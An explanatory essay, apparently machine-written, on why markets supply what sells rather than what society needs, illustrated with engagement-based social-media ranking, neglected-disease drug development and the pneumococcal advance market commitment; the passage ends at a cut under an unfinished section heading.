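# Why what sells can differ from what society needs, with social media as the example

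## What is the difference between what sells and what society needs?

A market supplies a product when somebody will pay enough to cover the cost of making it. Whether people in a given place need the product, meaning they would come to serious harm without it, is a separate question. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century over how closely what sells matches what people need. Social networks are a useful example because their companies offer much the same product in nearly every country, while countries differ greatly in what they lack.

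Imagine a country where two ethnic groups are close to open violence and many people have just bought their first phone. Within a few years, millions of them use a free social network, but the country has no working way to stop a rumour. Nobody who reads the local language is on duty to check a false post about a murder, and nobody can reach the people who have already read it. A service that did this might save lives, but unlike the network, it would not bring in revenue. Myanmar was in something like this position in the 2010s, and Facebook (2018) agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite offline violence there.

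### The basic terms

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a product. It depends on income as well as desire. A parent with four dollars left this week can offer at most four dollars for a child's medicine, however ill the child is. Consumer surplus is the value buyers put on a product minus what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $30 for a pair of shoes but got them for $20 has a surplus of $10. Both sides of a voluntary sale expect to gain from it, and the Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Social Sciences' *Markets and Economic Theory* (2013) gives this as a main reason market exchange matters morally.

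A sale can also benefit or harm people other than the buyer and seller, which is called an external effect. Philosophy Talk's *The Moral Costs of Markets* gives the example of a gas-guzzling car. The driver gets the car, the car company and the oil company get the money, and bystanders breathe the dirty air.

Something is a social need if people in a given place suffer serious harm without it, whether or not they can pay for it. A mosquito net is a social need in a malarial district but not in Oslo. A welfare weight is how much a dollar's worth of benefit to one person counts compared with a dollar's worth to another. If a farm labourer has a weight of 3 and a banker a weight of 1, a $10 gain to the labourer counts as much as a $30 gain to the banker.

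A product's social value is the sum of everyone's gains and losses in dollars, whether from surplus, profit or external effects, with each multiplied by that person's welfare weight. In an invented example, 900 of a town's 1,000 people use a free network that each values at $10 a month, and the owner makes a profit of $1,000 a month from advertisers. The other 100 people keep market stalls, and each loses $60 a month in trade because of rumours on the network. If every weight is 1, the monthly total is $9,000 + $1,000 − $6,000, a gain of $4,000. If the stallholders have a weight of 2 because they are poorer, the total is $10,000 − $12,000, a loss of $2,000. The owner's profit is $1,000 in both cases.

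Waldmann (2014) argues in *Welfare Economics* that no version is neutral, even the one with equal weights, because any claim about total welfare rests on an ethical assumption about whose gains count and for how much. Economists can decline to compare one person's welfare with another's, and for a long time many did. But they can then draw no interesting conclusions about inequality, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

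### What counts as a need

The definition of social need depends on the idea of harm, but not everyone accepts that harm separates needs from strong wants. On a preference-based view, what is good for people is getting what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed, and a need is just an especially important want. The philosopher Brian Barry argued that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to get Y", so only Y matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that people once saw refrigerators, central heating and internet access as nice to have, and many now call them needs. This raises the suspicion that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect. Someone who holds this view can be fairly comfortable using willingness to pay as a measure of need, perhaps after correcting for income.

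Defenders of basic needs answer that the word "need" sometimes already implies a purpose, as when we say a dehydrated person needs water. David Wiggins, for example, treats avoiding harm as part of what such a need is. David Braybrooke draws up a list of needs by asking what people must have in order to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. The list includes food, rest, companionship and freedom from harassment, which he takes to include not living in continual fear. So a population that hears every week of an impending massacre lacks something on Braybrooke's list that can't be bought in a shop. These writers also separate a need from whatever satisfies it, so different products can meet the same universal need in different places. Everyone needs protection from environmental hazards, but, to take the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, sensible precautions for Inuit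 differ from those in a region where mosquitoes carry disease.

Sen (1979) reaches a similar conclusion in *Equality of What?* through the example of a man with a physical disability and a sunny temperament. A policy of maximising total happiness gives him less income than others, because each extra dollar adds less to his happiness than to theirs. A policy of equalising happiness gives him nothing extra, because he is already as content as anyone. Comparing his rights, income and opportunities with his neighbours' gives no reason to help him either, because they are the same. Sen argues that if he still has a claim to help with getting about, it must rest on what he is able to do. Sen calls the relevant abilities basic capabilities, which include moving about, being adequately fed, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the social life of the community. Willingness to pay would also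 be a poor guide to the man's claim, because contentment and poverty can both lower the amount he would pay.

Social networks offer a way to take part in community life, so the capability view doesn't count against them from the outset. Sen also grants that how capabilities are weighted must depend on the society. The broader idea of capability covers trivial options, like being able to buy a sports car, as well as vital ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that once advocates of the view restrict it to basic capabilities, they face much the same task as needs theorists, which is to work out what people must have to avoid harm.

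Another worry is who decides what people need. James Griffin imagines a group of scholars choosing between a bigger library and exercise equipment. The equipment meets a need (health) and the library only a want, yet the scholars prefer the library, and it would be odd for an outsider to overrule them. Critics fear that officials who distribute goods by need will constantly overrule people in this way. The usual reply is that people in need can take part in the decision and refuse what is offered. This reply is limited, because people who have lived with little may have learned not to ask for more. But users don't decide alone in a market either, because companies influence what they see. In *Algorithms, Lies, and Social Media*, Lewandowsky and Kozyreva call it paternalistic for a company to favour anger in what it shows people, and more so when it does this in secret.

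The dispute matters little when survival is at stake, because almost any theory ranks staying alive near the top and almost everyone prefers it. It matters more for milder things, where the theories differ, such as whether a person who scrolls for two hours a night has got what they wanted.

### When markets waste nothing

Economists have a precise form of the idea that markets serve people well, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Its main conditions are these:

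- Markets are complete: everything people care about has a market and a price.
- Competition is perfect: no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- No sale has external effects.

If all of this holds, the market outcome is Pareto optimal, which means no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

If a person would prefer something to what they bought, it must cost more than they had to spend, or they would have bought it. Now suppose there were a different allocation of goods that some people liked better and nobody liked less. At market prices, those goods would cost more in total than what people have now. But profit-maximising firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot produce those goods.

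The theorem does not imply that market outcomes are fair. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto optimal, since any change would make the owner worse off. Nor does the theorem imply that markets meet the most urgent needs. If a medicine for penniless children goes unmade because somebody else would have to pay for it, that does not count as waste by the theorem's standard. A companion theorem partly addresses these problems by showing that, under somewhat stricter conditions, a society can reach any Pareto optimal outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. In practice, governments rarely know enough about individuals to redistribute without changing how people behave, and prices continue to reflect unequal purchasing power.

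The conditions also fail more easily than they appear to. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, the outcome is generally wasteful, even by a standard that allows for the missing information. A government that knew no more than the traders could still find a change that helps some people and hurts nobody, although passing it into law is much harder than finding it in theory.

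### Who buys what on a social network

Most large social networks depend on advertising for their income. They operate in a two-sided market, where a company needs two groups of customers at once and sets separate terms for each. Users give the network their attention and personal data in exchange for seeing posts, and advertisers pay the network to reach those users. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $59.4 billion (about 98%) from advertising (Meta, 2026). An average of 3.60 billion people used its apps each day that June, so advertising brought in roughly $16.50 per daily user for the quarter.

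A social media company's money therefore comes mostly from advertisers. Lewandowsky and Kozyreva conclude that platforms serve the needs of advertisers rather than those of consumers, which is a bit too strong, because a network that people dislike enough to leave has no attention to sell. Users do have some influence over the company, but mainly through whether they come back and how long they stay. An hour they regret can earn the company as much as one they value.

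Newspapers long relied on a similar arrangement. The Brookings policy brief *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022) describes news as a public good, because one person can know it without leaving less for others and a publisher can hardly stop readers from passing it on. Publishers could therefore collect only a fraction of what the news was worth to society, and advertising covered much of the cost. When advertisers moved online, newsrooms cut jobs and many local papers closed. Readers still needed local news, but the papers had lost advertising income that never had much to do with that need.

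Social networks fall well short of the theorem's conditions. The clearest failure is that they have external effects. A false post can lead a mob to attack someone who has never opened an account, and Brookings counts political polarisation and misinformation among the costs that networks impose on society. Markets are also incomplete, since nobody sells "fewer rumours in this district". Every resident would benefit no matter who paid, so each has reason to wait for someone else to pay.

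Users are poorly informed. Lewandowsky and Kozyreva report estimates that 27 to 62 percent of users do not know that software selects what appears in their feed. They also compare a network with a car. A buyer whose car disappoints knows what it cost and what went wrong, but a user whose mood gets worse over a year can hardly tell whether the network contributed. Competition is harder to judge from the outside, since size alone does not prove that a company can dictate terms. But users who move to a rival cannot take their friends along, whereas the theorem assumes many small sellers that buyers can switch between freely.

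### Profit and engagement as proxy objectives

An optimising system scores the available options and picks those that score highest. Ranking, the automatic ordering of posts that decides what each user sees first, is an example. The software predicts how likely a user is to click on each candidate post, comment on it, share it or linger over it, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It then uses the user's reactions to improve its next predictions. Clicks, comments, shares and time spent are together called engagement, which Brookings notes tracks advertising revenue closely. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or society want. Profit can also be seen as a proxy objective. Investors move money towards whatever earns more and managers drop what earns less, which produces a search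 for high profit that no single person directs. This search wastes nothing under the theorem's conditions, but where they fail, profit leaves out any harm or benefit without a price, as well as the needs of anyone without money. The comparison is imperfect because managers, unlike a ranking formula, answer to laws and their own consciences. Still, it shows that a system can do exactly what its owner wants and serve everyone else badly. Brookings calls success by the owner's standard direct alignment and success by society's standard social alignment, and judges that Twitter's ranking had achieved the first but made only mixed progress on the second.

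### Three separate claims

People who complain that social networks fail society may have quite different things in mind.

One claim is that a social network is harmful, meaning that people are worse off with it than without it. To test this, researchers have to compare people or places that have the network with similar ones that do not, and measure the effects on non-users as well as users. If the claim is true, the remedy is to change or restrict the network.

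Another is that the product is fine but something more urgent goes unmade. The network in the imaginary country might harm nobody, and the lack of a rumour service would still be a serious failure. The relevant evidence here is the size of the unmet need and the cost of meeting it. Closing the network would not help, because somebody would still have to pay for the missing service.

The remaining claim is that the product suits most places but not this one. An unverified post about a street fight is a nuisance in a country with trusted police and a working press, but it may get people killed where neither exists. Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond* quotes a United Nations recommendation based on this reasoning, that social media companies should study the likely effects on human rights before they enter a new market, especially one with ethnic or religious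 tensions. The remedy is to adapt the product to the place, or to stay out until that is possible.

The claim that urgent things go unmade is compatible with either of the other two claims, but those two conflict, because a product that does harm everywhere cannot also suit most places. A massacre in one country therefore isn't enough to show that social networks are bad in general. Likewise, an experiment that paid Americans to give up Facebook for a month could reveal a good deal about its effects on Americans, but very little about its effects in a country where the police take sides.

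## Why do markets leave some needs unmet even when every sale is voluntary?

A voluntary sale usually leaves both sides better off, so needs often go unmet because a sale never happens. The people who need the product may have too little money, or the seller may have no way to charge them. Much of the benefit may go to people outside the sale, or there may be too few buyers to cover the cost of getting started. These four problems can occur together, but the usual defences of markets are much stronger against some of them than others.

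### Demand weighted by income

Suppose a social network and a flood-warning service each cost $10 million to build and almost nothing to run. The network would earn $1 from each of 100 million users, or $100 million. The warning service would cover 5 million poor people on a flood plain and could earn $1 from each, or $5 million. Investors would build the network but not the warning service.

Now suppose that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so that it is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the average income. If the people on the flood plain are that poor, their dollars get a welfare weight of 10, and their $5 million counts as $50 million. The service was therefore worth building, provided that people on average incomes paid the $10 million. The network was also worth building, since its users have average incomes and its $100 million needs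 no adjustment, so the market failed only by not providing the service.

The result doesn't depend on a weight as high as 10. Any weight above 2 lifts the benefit above the cost, and the same rule gives a weight above 2 to anyone with less than half the average income. The rule also implies that if two people would gain equally from a product but one has a tenth of the other's income, the poorer person will offer about a tenth as much for it, and so will have about a tenth of the influence on whether anyone makes it.

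By the same weights, however, giving the $10 million to the people on the flood plain would be worth $100 million, twice as much as the service. Each person would get $2, but values the service at only $1. So the calculation shows that the service is better than leaving the money with people on average incomes, but not that it is better than giving out cash. Anyone who wants to fund the service itself needs a further reason. Officials might steal the cash on its way, people who have never seen a bad flood might underestimate the danger, or each household's $1 might leave out what the warning is worth to its neighbours.

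### Public goods and external effects

The example also depends on the service being able to collect its $5 million, which it can't do if it warns people by siren. Everyone on the flood plain hears the siren whether or not they have paid, so each household does best by letting the others pay. If one household in ten pays anyway, the revenue is $500,000. Higher incomes wouldn't solve the problem, because households that could easily afford the service would still hear the siren without paying.

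The siren is a public good, like news. To charge for warnings, a company would have to exclude non-payers, for example by sending the warnings only to subscribers' phones. That would make the service worse, because it would withhold a life-saving message that costs almost nothing to send.

Sellers also ignore external effects. Suppose a dose of vaccine costs $8 to make and a buyer would pay $6 for the protection. The dose would also lower the neighbours' risk of catching the disease, which is worth $5 to them. It is worth $11 in all, but no sale takes place because the neighbours aren't part of the deal. When the external effects are harmful, such as rumours about people who have never joined a network, the market supplies too much of the product that causes them.

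### Fixed costs and small audiences

Writing software, testing a drug or setting up a radio station costs about the same however many people use the result, which favours products for large audiences who want much the same thing. If 15 million people lived on the flood plain instead of 5 million, a warning service that could charge them would earn $15 million and somebody would build it, although no individual would need it more.

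The economist Joel Waldfogel called this "the tyranny of the market" in a book of that name. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he thinks it happens whenever production has substantial fixed costs and groups of consumers want different things. Companies then make products for large groups with shared tastes, and may make nothing for people with unusual tastes. Marginal Revolution's review of the book, *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), gives the example of live performances of Samuel Beckett, which New York can support and Topeka, Kansas, probably can't.

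Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, studied American radio and estimated how much weight the mix of stations on air implicitly gave to each group's welfare. The weight was two to three times higher for white listeners than for Black listeners, and one and a half to two times higher for non-Hispanic listeners than for Hispanic listeners. A station owner without any prejudice can contribute to this gap by considering only revenue.

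Fixed costs can keep a product off the market even when its buyers would together pay more than it costs. Imagine a news service in a minority language that costs $10 million to set up. Three million readers would pay up to $1 for it and 2 million would pay up to $4, so it is worth $11 million to them in total. At a price of $1, everyone subscribes and the service earns $5 million. At $4, only 2 million subscribe and it earns $8 million, which is the most it can earn at any single price and still less than the setup cost.

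Michael Spence pointed out a related problem in 1975 with the quality of the products that firms do sell. A firm with some power over its price bases its decisions about quality on what an improvement is worth to the buyer closest to leaving, because that buyer limits how much it can charge. The improvement's value to society depends on what it is worth to all buyers. If loyal customers care about safety and wavering ones care about novelty, the firm will tend to spend too little on safety.

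### Drugs for diseases of the poor

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, kills almost everyone who goes untreated. In the late 1990s, doctors were still treating it with melarsoprol, a drug that contains arsenic and killed about one in 20 of the patients who received it. A safer drug existed, but its manufacturer stopped making it in 1995 because the drug made no money, according to Anderson (2026), *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*.

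The best-known measure of this kind of neglect comes from Trouiller and colleagues (2002), in *Drug development for neglected diseases*. Of 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999, they found only 16 for tropical diseases and tuberculosis, or about 1 percent. That count was probably too low. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated it by the same method and got 32, though they also found that five of the original 16 didn't belong in the period. Thirty-two is still very few, and they too concluded that these were bad years for neglected diseases.

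Later counts use somewhat different definitions, but the share of new products that are for neglected diseases has stayed low. *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000-11)* reports 37 of 850, or 4 percent. Only four of the 37 were new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active molecule. Julião (2019) reports in *Neglected diseases continue to require attention despite progress* that from January 2012 to September 2018 the share was 8 of 256, or 3 percent, for diseases that made up 11 percent of the global disease burden. Two of the eight were new chemical entities.

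The most recent broad count, by Policy Cures Research, looks better. It lists 183 products for neglected diseases that a regulator or the World Health Organization (WHO) approved between 1999 and 2023, 64 percent of them in the last ten years of that period. However, the list includes diagnostic tests, and Sanchez (2026) notes that most of the products are reformulated or repurposed compounds rather than new ones.

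Drug companies might neglect a disease because its patients are poor, or because it has too few patients to cover the fixed cost of drug trials. Rare diseases help separate these explanations, because they have few patients but many of those patients live in rich countries. *Profits First, Health Second* reports that in 2021 drug companies spent $580 million on research into neglected diseases, which affect about a billion people, and $35.3 billion on rare diseases, which affect a few hundred million. That is 58 cents per person compared with about $100. Some governments encourage rare-disease research with extra years of exclusive sales, which accounts for part of the gap. But exclusive sales are valuable only if somebody can pay a high price, so income seems to matter more here than the number of patients.

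### Creating a paying customer

An advance market commitment is a promise by donors to top up the price of a product for poor buyers, made before firms have invested in supplying it. On the flood plain, donors could promise $1.50 for every person covered by a working service, and they would pay nothing if nobody built it. If the company could also collect $1 from each user, it would take in $12.5 million and have a reason to build.

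*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why the timing of a promise to pay matters. A vaccine maker has to pay for research and a factory before it sells a dose. Once it has spent the money, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose, and the firm will still sell because it earns a small margin on each dose. A firm that foresees this builds a small factory or doesn't develop the vaccine at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

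Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the first such scheme, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the WHO estimated killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, supervised the launch in 2009. Firms had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Planners expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised a given percentage of those doses received the same percentage of the fund. Pfizer and GSK each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the expected need, so each was entitled to $225 million on top of the ordinary price.

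The designers tied the money to capacity because if the fund had just added a subsidy to each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected all the money. A bigger factory would only have brought it in sooner.

Supply of the pneumococcal conjugate vaccine to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses a year in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to the final independent evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). By 2019 the vaccine reached 49 percent of children in the countries that Gavi supports, just above the world average of 48 percent. Kremer and colleagues estimate the number of lives saved at about 700,000.

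The vaccine might have achieved some of this without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues admit that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. As a rough guide, they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. If the vaccine had spread only at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. Gavi's evaluators compared it with three other vaccines and concluded that the commitment probably raised coverage, although they learned that Pfizer and GSK had planned at least part of their expansion before the commitment began.

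The scheme did much less for research. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, at a price poor countries couldn't afford. Kremer and colleagues reply in effect that the old vaccine was designed for strains common in rich countries, but they agree that better ones were already in late trials. The evaluators found no proof that the commitment sped up vaccine development. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived in 2020, five years later than planned. By then 82 percent of the fund had gone to Pfizer and GSK, and shortages of pneumococcal vaccine between 2012 and 2014 had delayed its introduction in 23 countries.

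MSF also argues that the price was too high. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the firms would probably have taken less, but the donors didn't know this when they made the offer. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the firms would refuse, because missed vaccinations do so much more harm than overpayment. This is a good argument for erring on the generous side, but a weaker answer to MSF's other demand, that manufacturers be required to disclose their costs. The price has since fallen, and Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) mentions a version for poorer countries at $2 a dose. In 2024, 67 percent of the world's one-year-olds had received all three doses.

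Donors and governments can also reward the wrong thing. Since 2007 the United States has given a voucher to any company that wins American approval for a qualifying product against a tropical disease. The voucher speeds up the review of another drug, and companies have sold vouchers for up to $290 million. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) found that the programme awarded 14 vouchers between 2007 and 2024, about half of them for products that countries with the disease had already approved or used. Knight Therapeutics gathered existing studies of miltefosine, a drug that India had approved in 2002, won American approval in 2014 and sold its voucher for $125 million. The programme used American approval as a proxy for getting treatment to patients, so a company could earn a voucher without treating anyone new. Some vouchers went to more useful products, including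 bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug of which about 800,000 courses have since been supplied.

Grants to non-profit developers are the other main approach, and one of these developers has transformed the treatment of sleeping sickness. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative worked with the drug company Sanofi to develop acoziborole, which cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the drug in June 2026. But the demand that donors create lasts only while they keep paying, and Anderson reports that funding for neglected-disease research at such partnerships fell for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. In 2026 a senior German official warned the partnerships that funders could no longer promise to keep good ones going.

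### The case for markets

Even a market with all four problems may be better than the alternatives. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, much of it about particular times and places, and that no planner could collect it. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price goes up. People who use tin then use less, without having to know why the price rose.

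Soviet central planning also left needs unmet. In *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, grecowansley retells a 1989 account of cars without windscreen wipers, which thieves stole because replacements were so hard to find. Soviet factories could make wipers, but the planners had no good way of knowing how many would break or go missing, and little incentive to find out. A shop that sells car parts, by contrast, profits from having them in stock.

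Hayek's argument is a powerful one against replacing prices with a plan, but it does not solve the problem of income weighting. Prices reflect what people know only if those people have money to act on it. A family on the flood plain may know exactly where the water rises first, but its dollar will have almost no effect on what investors build. The argument also does not cover public goods and external effects, because the relevant price is missing. It is more useful for choosing a remedy. If poor people know their own circumstances better than donors do, giving them money will often be better than choosing products for them, which strengthens the case for cash on the flood plain.

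The pneumococcal scheme partly supports Hayek, because its managers had to forecast demand. MSF blames the early shortages on forecasts that were too low. Gavi's evaluators say the forecasts were persistently too high, which left manufacturers with the cost of unsold stock and made them trust the forecasts less. Both criticisms may be fair, but for different years.

Harold Demsetz raised a different objection in 1969, in reply to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in research, partly because others can copy the results. Demsetz complained that economists take a "nirvana approach", comparing real markets with an ideal and calling for government action whenever the market falls short. He argued that they should compare real markets with real governments, whose officials also lack information and have interests of their own. Kremer and colleagues give an example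 of how government can fall short. A company whose product is nearly ready has more reason to lobby for a commitment than one with an early idea, so political pressure favours the products that need the least research.

Demsetz's argument applies best to public goods and external effects, where the textbook remedy is government action. It also has some force against Waldfogel. The Independent Institute's *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"* compares the market with a government that supplies ties in one colour, chosen by majority vote. Someone who wants a blue tie may be badly served by a market with high fixed costs, but is sure to go without if the majority votes for red. Demsetz's argument is weaker against income weighting, because a government needs to know less to send people money than to run a research programme.

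But Demsetz's test doesn't always favour the market. Before the pneumococcal commitment, poor countries could not afford the vaccine at the market price. The scheme that followed was clumsy and probably paid too much, but it still looks better than leaving those countries without a vaccine they could afford. The case for the American vouchers is much weaker. Demsetz was right that a flaw in a market doesn't justify every attempt to fix it, but by the same standard, a public programme shouldn't be dismissed just because it has flaws.

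Defenders of markets also point out that firms discover needs nobody had named. Few people would have told a planner in 1990 that they needed a search engine. This is the best reply to the fixed-cost problem, because new products can bring scattered customers together or make small audiences cheaper to serve. Marginal Revolution calls Waldfogel too pessimistic for this reason, since satellite radio can reach people in thinly populated areas that could not support many local stations. Firms also sometimes find ways to pay for public goods. Broadcasters who could not charge listeners sold advertising, as social networks do now. But advertisers pay more to reach people with more to spend, so services funded by advertising still give more weight to those people's needs.

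Discovery helps less when the people who need a product can't pay for it. Moxidectin, a drug that kills parasites, was already widely used in animals in the 1990s. It wasn't approved to treat people with river blindness until 2018, as Goh and colleagues note, and the approval went to a non-profit company. Sullivan (2025), who heads that company, writes in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* that it began supplying the drug for treatment in Ghana in January 2025.

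## Does a feed built to hold attention give users what they want?

Most people pay nothing to use a social network, so no price shows how much they value what they see. Companies look at behaviour instead. If someone comments on a post or watches a video to the end, the software treats this as a sign that they want more posts like it. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Choices are a less reliable guide when someone is scrolling through a feed at midnight than when they are choosing a pair of shoes.

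### How ranking works

X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code behind its feed in 2023 and released a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what happens when a user opens the main feed:

1. The software collects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. It removes posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen.
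3. For each remaining post, a model predicts the chance that this user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking it, replying to it or reposting it.
4. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results to get a score.
5. It adjusts the score. By default it multiplies by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply.
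6. It sorts the posts by score and inserts advertisements.

X has not published its current weights. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 document in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author then engaged with the reply.

The weights can determine which post a user sees first. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it. For a stranger's insulting post about politics, the chances are 2 percent and 3 percent. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005, or about 0.24. The insulting post scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83, which falls to about 0.62 after the reduction for strangers, so it still ranks first. If a reply counted the same as a like, the photo would rank first, with a score of about 0.11 to the insulting post's 0.04. The user's habits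 are the same in both cases, and only the company's weights differ. The formula also gives a furious reply the same weight as a grateful one.

A company can use the same arithmetic for purposes that have little to do with users' tastes. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies that boost, but the prediction model still receives the author's checkmark status, and outsiders can't tell how much difference it makes.

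### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented change of weights took place at Facebook. The company had given users five emoji reactions besides the like, including "love", "wow" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking counted each of these as five likes, according to internal documents reported by Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The theory was that posts with many reactions kept people on Facebook. In January 2018 the company reorganised its feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which combined likes, reactions, comments and reshares. It wanted people to talk to each other more and scroll passively less.

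The team had little time to choose the weights. In an internal note from December 2017, quoted by CNN, someone at Facebook asked how to set them by "rigorous research and science" in little more than a month. Facebook told CNN that it had developed the measure through a good deal of research and tested several versions before launch.

Staff later warned that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because these drew comments and reactions, according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* recounts that unnamed parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told the company the change had "forced them to skew negative". Jonah Peretti, the head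 of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content". If these accounts are right, the weights changed what people wrote as well as the order in which others saw it, so a user who switched off ranking would still have found angrier posts in the feed.

Facebook's spokesman told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social networks existed. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight given to reactions mostly promoted posts that people loved. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but the pattern across all posts may not hold for political ones. A company study from November 2019, which Canal Meio quotes, found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common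 on misinformation and low-quality news than on other posts about civic life and health.

These documents are weaker evidence than an experiment. Publishers who lose traffic have their own reasons to blame the ranking, and politics may have been getting angrier anyway. But the documents do show that people inside the company, who had far better data than anyone outside, thought engagement was a poor guide to what they had hoped to achieve.

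### A user with two selves

A company that wanted only to make its users happy, with no interest in profit, could still fail to do so by maximising engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may hope somebody will take the bowl away. A host who goes only by what guests eat will refill the bowl in either case.

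The user in their model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay, by comparing what it expects from the rest of the session with what else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. The outcome depends on four numbers:

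- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

If the user opens the app at all, the averages are:

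Posts seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the part with *q* covers posts the user wants to see, and the part with *p* covers posts the user sees only because it is hard to stop. Unwanted posts make the session longer but reduce its value.

In a simple example, each post takes a minute, a minute elsewhere is worth 1, a wanted post is worth 7 and *q* is 0.9. With no moreishness, the user stays for ten minutes on average and gains 6 from each compared with a minute elsewhere, for a net value of 60. If the company then finds posts that are just as good but very hard to stop watching, with *p* at about 98 percent, the user gets the same ten good minutes but stays for another fifty, each worth 1 less than a minute elsewhere. The session now lasts an hour, so a company that judged the feed by time spent would rate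 it six times as good as the old one, although its net value by the user's own reflective judgement has fallen from 60 to 10.

Engagement is highest when the user gains nothing from the visit. If the company raises *p* slightly more, to above 98.4 percent, the user wastes more than sixty minutes per visit on average, so the net value falls below zero and the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

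In this model, a rise in engagement can be good for users. If the posts improve, so that the reflective self wants more of them, users spend more time on the feed and get more value from it. Posts can also become both more enjoyable and harder to stop reading, in which case the user's gain may rise for a while and then fall. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which of these is happening.

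It is open to dispute whether users' reflective preferences should override their choices. Someone who watches football clips for an hour and then says in a survey that they would rather have read the news may just be giving the respectable answer. This is partly why economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements. The model also leaves out harm to anyone besides the user. It assumes that people can predict how a visit will go, though real users may be less good at this. That assumption favors social networks, because people in the model stay away when a visit isn't worth it, so the network leaves nobody worse off on average.

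Software may also learn to predict users' impulses more easily than their judgements. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, so a system that learns from behaviour will predict them better. This is plausible, but showing how much it matters requires comparing real feeds.

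### What users say about their own feeds

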